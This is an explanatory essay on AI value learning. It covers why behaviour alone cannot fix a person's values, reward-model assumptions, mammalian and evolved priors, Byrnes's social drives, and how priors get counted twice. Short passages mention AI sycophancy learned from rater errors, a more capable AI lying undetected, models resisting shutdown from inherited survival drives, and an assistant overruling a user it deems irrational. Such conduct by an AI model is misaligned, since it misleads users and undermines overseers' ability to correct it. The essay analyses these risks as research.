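Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, doesn't favour the sensible explanation of someone's behaviour. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, simplicity doesn't rule out the explanation that a woman wants people to lose their wallets but always fails to make it happen.

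Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Nadia does has a million lines. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour also reproduce it, with perhaps one more line to apply the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million lines. A degenerate explanation needs only the million-line program and a few more lines, for instance to give a score of 1 to whatever action the program produces. It is therefore about as simple as any explanation could be.

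The sensible explanation also has to specify which of Nadia's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this could take with the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to include, for example, why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but haven't proved, that such details make the sensible explanation longer than the degenerate ones.

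Critics doubt the conjecture. Nadia's brain presumably produces her behaviour using something like wishes and plans, so the shortest program for that behaviour may already contain them, and the sensible explanation would then add little to its length. Critics also point out that a similar argument applies to physics. Many combinations of laws and starting conditions would produce the same history of the universe, including a "law" that just lists everything that happens, yet physicists can tell laws from starting conditions.

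If the critics are right, the sensible explanation is only as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still can't pick it out. The reversed explanation is also at most a few characters longer than the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a degenerate explanation is still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard cases, but probably not mixtures of them.

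A value learner therefore has to assume at least one thing about what a person wants, or how rationally they pursue it, that it cannot learn by observing their behaviour. This is called a *normative assumption*. One example is the assumption that people seldom work steadily against their own wishes.

### Whether people have already written the assumptions down

People routinely judge each other's motives without much trouble. *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, notes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias and almost nobody defends it as something people value. Such agreement shows up in writing. For example, Nadia might return a wallet late with a note that reads, "Sorry, I should have rung you last week." Anyone who believes her can rule out the greedy explanation, that she wanted the delay, and the reversed one, that she wanted to keep the wallet from its owner. Diaries,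 advice columns, apologies and memoirs contain a great many such remarks, so the assumptions that a value learner needs may already be in its training text.

The reply is that a remark is just more behaviour. The reversed explanation can account for Nadia's note by adding that she wants to gloat but always apologises instead. Reading the note as evidence of her wishes assumes that what people say about their regrets is true, and *Normative assumptions* accepts that no observation could establish this. But the post does show that once a system takes expressions of regret as accurate, the explanations in which people work against themselves need extra complications, so a preference for simplicity starts to favour the sensible explanation.

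The assumption is only roughly right, because it depends on circumstances such as whether the person is speaking in private. A defendant who hopes for a shorter sentence has a reason to sound sorry. *Normative assumptions*, a follow-up post, extends the idea from regret to everything people say about themselves. This makes the problem larger, since people sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out.

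A language model could learn from text which apologies people tend to believe, but it would then be relying on those people's judgement, and someone could ask why their judgement should count. People's judgements of rationality also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another study in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. However much text a system learns from, a designer still has to decide whose judgements it should follow.

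Developers already make such decisions, usually without describing them as assumptions about human nature. They train reward models with a formula based on the assumption that raters tend to choose the response they value more. The chance that a rater picks A over B then depends on r(A) − r(B), where r is how much the rater values each response. Suppose instead that raters' true values are v = −r and that they tend to choose the response they value less. The chance that they pick A then depends on v(B) − v(A), which is the same number. Both cases predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons could show that raters prefer what they choose, and developers rely on an assumption that almost nobody would dispute.

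The formula also makes a riskier assumption, that raters' mistakes are random. If raters regularly choose flattering answers against their better judgement, the reward model will treat flattery as something they value. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty on agreement that replaces this with a different normative assumption, that the extra agreement produced by training on ratings is a mistake. We can't tell from the ratings alone which assumption is right.

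### What this means for systems that imitate

The theorem applies less directly to language models, because a model that predicts text doesn't have to split anyone's behaviour into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction, and the behaviour a model learns to predict includes people's comments on each other's mistakes. A good enough imitator will produce the comment that Nadia should have returned the wallet sooner, because people would say so, and it doesn't need a theory of what she really wants to do this.

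The difficulty returns when people want a system to do more than imitate them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour: the system may have to outperform people, work in new surroundings, or have goals that people can inspect. A system that copies how Nadia handles lost property will be a week late. To handle it as she would wish, the system has to treat her delay as a mistake and her honesty as a value. A language model can learn that distinction from human judgments if people have already made them.

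Suppose a railway company asks an AI system to return 10,000 lost phones to their owners, and the quickest way is to unlock every phone and search its photos for faces and addresses. Most people would glance at a lock screen to find an owner's name, and most would object to a stranger reading their messages, but few have considered a search like this one. The system has to extend people's judgments about small cases to a large one, and different answers about the large case fit those judgments equally well.

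The theorem therefore refutes step 5 if "adds nothing" is taken literally, because human data can't determine which part of human behaviour a system should follow. But the normative assumption that a designer has to add may be quite small. An instruction such as "follow people's considered judgements where these conflict with their habits" doesn't mention cruelty, fairness or anything else that might have evolved. A designer can add it and leave the rest to the data, so the weak version of the argument still holds with a small change.

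Armstrong and Mindermann also give the strong version some support. They reason that people face the same problem as machines when they interpret one another, and that because people's interpretations often agree, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This resembles the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, except that children would need these assumptions no matter how much evidence they had. But the inborn part could be very small. A child who assumes that other people want roughly what she would want in their place can learn a great deal from there.

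### Mammalian emotions as a starting point

If designers have to build in a prior, they might take it from biology. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes that human values have three components: values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. It suggests giving a value learner the mammalian component as a rough first guess, which the learner would then refine by observing people.

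Sarma and Hay take the content of that guess from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share. These are seeking (exploring and looking for what one needs), rage, fear, lust, care for offspring and loved ones, panic or grief at separation, and play. Each involves old structures deep in the brain. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI with these systems at its core working through all of the world's digitised literature and film and gradually learning the finer points of human society.

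The main benefit they claim is that the system could learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They describe a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but fails to notice that the family loves it. As a rough illustration, suppose the pet is a rabbit, and the robot will treat it as a companion only when the odds reach 99 to 1. Each observation, such as a child stroking the rabbit, is twice as likely if the rabbit is a companion as if it is food. Starting from even odds, the robot needs seven such observations. If it starts with a prior of 16 to 1 that mammals bond with the animals they live with, it needs three. On a farm that raises rabbits for meat, the same prior favors the wrong conclusion, and the robot needs 11 observations to reach the right one.

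Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared mammalian core would reveal agreement beneath apparent conflicts. Two friends who argue over whether to eat Indian or Italian food may both want spice and noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant would suit them both. This is plausible for some conflicts, but the core also includes rage and fear, and no option will satisfy two people who each want to dominate the other.

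Sarma and Hay did not build or test their proposal, and it doesn't specify whether the seven systems would describe the people the AI serves or drive the AI. A description could be useful, because an assistant that knows people fly into rages can wait before sending a user's angry email, but several of the systems would be alarming as drives. Sarma and Hay seem to want both, since they describe the result as mammalian values merged with the cognition of an AI.

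### Copying the sources of human kindness

Byrnes expects that pursuing outcomes will dilute whatever a system learned by imitating people, and he wants to build some human drives into a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does. *We need a field of reward function design* argues that inferring values from behaviour may not work for such a system. One obstacle is that its designers might not know which parts of its learned picture of the world represent a person or what that person values.

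*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has wiring shaped by natural selection and sends out the rewards that steer the learning. If an acquaintance, Rita, implies that you are stupid, it hurts, but no gene could specify which brain cells will come to represent Rita or the remark. Fixed circuits therefore have to respond to concepts that each person must learn, which Byrnes calls a *symbol grounding problem*.

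Byrnes thinks goslings show one kind of solution. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude inborn detector responds to anything that looks vaguely like a mother, even a boot or a box. In his sketch, the detector trains a second circuit to recognise that particular object. The second circuit then stops learning, and the gosling follows whatever that circuit recognises. For human feelings, he suggests a different mechanism. Seeing a man get punched in the stomach activates some of the same learned patterns as getting punched oneself, so the inborn circuits receive a weak signal of what the man feels and can react to it. The reaction may be kind or cruel, depending on who the man is.

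*Social drives 1* sorts these reactions into four kinds of reward. *Sympathy* makes it pleasant when a friend is happy and unpleasant when a friend suffers. *Approval* makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. Both are reversed for enemies, so it is pleasant when they suffer (*schadenfreude*) and pleasant to pick a fight with them (*provocation*).

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes proposes building two social drives, sympathy and approval, into an AI and leaving out the other two. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that cared only about how people feel might keep everyone permanently on heroin. In people, approval grows into pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of others' wishes, and Byrnes hopes that approval would hold sympathy in check in an AI. Even in humans, sympathy makes another person's pain unpleasant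 to witness, which gives people a motive to look away, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or hardly a person.

In Byrnes's account, a learned desire lasts only as long as rewards keep reinforcing it. If an AI picks up a liking for honesty from books and later training rewards it for lying, the liking should fade. A built-in reward for deserving people's good opinion, which an AI trained only on text lacks, would keep operating throughout that training, just as hunger does however much a person has read about food. This is probably the best argument that an explicit prior can supply more than a first guess.

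Nobody has built such a system, and the brain-like AI it would be part of doesn't exist. In *My AGI safety research*, written at the end of 2025, Byrnes said he did not yet know what would happen if someone gave an AI human-like social instincts. His biggest worry was that the instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives among others of similar power. People may be honest partly because they could get caught, and a far more intelligent system could make sure it was never caught. In the later notes, he concludes that pride in one's virtues could survive even an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set things up the right way. He also worries about what the AI would count as a person, since it could end up indifferent to humans or devoted to teddy bears.

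The neuroscience is unfinished too. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes its own account as a sketch. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk reports some evidence for it, including a 2023 finding that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. But the essay concedes that Byrnes's hypotheses about particular instincts are not fully worked out, and that his model has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. It also cites computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that simple general methods with a great deal of computing power tend to beat parts that people design by hand. This lesson counts against hand-built abilities more than hand-built goals, since more computing power doesn't settle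 what a system should aim for.

### Evolution as the definition of human values

Some alignment researchers propose defining "human values", which a value learner is meant to learn, as the preferences about outcomes that natural selection gave people. These include compromises, such as a sense of fairness, that let people live together in groups. Designers would build in this definition along with what evolutionary psychology has found so far, and AI systems would do the research to fill in the rest. The plan is meant for systems that already aim to learn and respect human values, and nobody has carried it out.

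The definition gives clear answers to some questions. For example, killing everyone strongly violates evolved intuitions. But proponents accept that these intuitions leave many outcomes unranked, which is why societies can differ so much without going against human nature. They also acknowledge that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

People don't always endorse their evolved preferences. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat that now makes many of them ill. Proponents of an explicit prior would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, but evolutionary theory doesn't settle that question. Someone who has learned to care about strangers on another continent may value that concern more than any inborn preference for neighbours. Equating human values with evolved ones is therefore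 itself a normative assumption, and many people would reject it.

The same researchers point out that human writing comes entirely from evolved creatures, which try to survive and look after their own interests. A base model that imitates the writers will reproduce those drives whenever it plays a human character. Hardly anybody wants these drives in an AI assistant, and natural selection could not have produced a creature that cared only for the welfare of an unrelated species. An explicit prior against self-preservation would therefore add something to the data by counteracting the drive to survive that it contains.

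Designers can't use evolution to decide which evolved traits to keep. Byrnes leaves out schadenfreude, any sensible user of the mammalian list would hesitate to include rage, and those who define values by evolution don't want their machines to have the survival instinct. In each case the designers would be choosing which parts of human nature to build in, and they would choose using adult judgement, much of which they learned from other people and from books.

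### When a prior is worth its cost

A prior matters most when evidence is scarce, and language models have plenty of evidence on most everyday moral questions. Their training text includes so many accounts of people loving their pet rabbits that a built-in fondness for pets would barely reduce what the models have to learn.

An explicit prior could help more with those who write nothing. A toddler who screams when her father leaves the room can't explain what is wrong, and a system with a good account of separation distress might interpret her screaming more accurately than one given only her parents' complaints about it. The same applies to a patient who can no longer speak, or to a dog.

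An explicit prior seems most useful in new situations, where data are also scarce, but evolution often can't supply one because what is new to human writers is often new to human evolution too. Our ancestors never had to decide whether to copy themselves onto another computer, or whether to let a colleague switch them off and correct their motives. Evolved biases either provide no guidance on such choices or favor a bad option, such as fighting to stay alive. Designers who want a prior for these cases will have to write it themselves, much as Tice and colleagues did with their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems.

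When observations can't distinguish between explanations, as with Nadia and the wallets, the prior never loses its influence. A million more wallets would not change the odds between the sensible explanation and the reversed one. Fortunately, nobody disputes most of the assumptions needed here, although some may seem too trivial to state.

A designer has to weigh these gains against the risk that the prior is wrong. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) argue in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* that research on human values needs a deliberate programme of replication before anyone uses it to design AI systems. They note that researchers disagree sharply about how far emotions are inborn. Some regard emotions as ancient programs, while others think people construct them largely through social learning and consider some of the evidence for ancient programs unreliable.

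The infant studies show how serious this could be. In 2016, a designer looking for an evolved evaluative prior would naturally have chosen the preference for helpers, and might have set its strength from the near-unanimous choices in the original experiment. In 2025, the large replication failed to reproduce those choices. A model trained on adults' writing would have learned to approve of helpers anyway, and would have needed no correction after the replication failed.

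An error about the planner can be worse than an error about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that believes a person is irrational can often best serve that person's supposed wishes by taking control away from them. If Nadia's assistant concludes that her delays are a weakness, it may cancel her afternoon plans so that she has to visit the wallet's owner, even though she might prefer to be late. A designer who builds in the assumption that people often act against their own interests therefore also gives the system a reason to overrule them.

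### Counting the same bias twice

An explicit prior can do harm even when it is correct, because the people who supply the data have usually applied it already. Suppose a rater watches a video of a man who picks up a wallet in a café and puts it in his pocket, and has to judge whether he is stealing it. From experience or instinct, the rater starts with odds of 4 to 1 that he is. The man then asks a waiter where the lost property goes, which is twice as likely if he is honest, so this evidence has odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying the two gives the rater's verdict:

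4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

The rater thinks that the man is probably a thief, with a probability of 67%. Now suppose the designers agree that suspicion is warranted in such cases. They build in the same prior of 4 to 1 and treat the verdict as fresh evidence:

4/1 × 2/1 = 8/1

The system now puts the probability that he is a thief at 89%. It had no evidence that the rater lacked, and the only new evidence in the video pointed to his innocence. This can also happen without an explicit prior, because the base model already acts as a prior when developers train it on ratings. If the base model has also learned odds of 4 to 1 from suspicious writers, all three together give odds of 32 to 1.

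More raters can make the error much larger. Suppose ten raters each see a different, independent piece of evidence about the man, and each piece is twice as likely if he is honest as if he is a thief. Each rater starts at odds of 4 to 1 that he is a thief and ends at 2 to 1. A system that multiplied the ten verdicts would get 1,024 to 1 against him. Someone who applied the prior once and then used all ten pieces of evidence would get 256 to 1 in his favour.

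A designer who knew that the raters' prior was 4 to 1 could divide it out of each verdict and recover the evidence. But the strength of a human bias is hard to measure, and people may not know their own biases, so it is safer to ask the raters what they noticed as well as what they concluded. "He asked the waiter about lost property" contains much less of a rater's suspicion than "he is probably a thief". The system could then combine ten such reports and apply the prior once, or leave it out if it turned out to be a prejudice.
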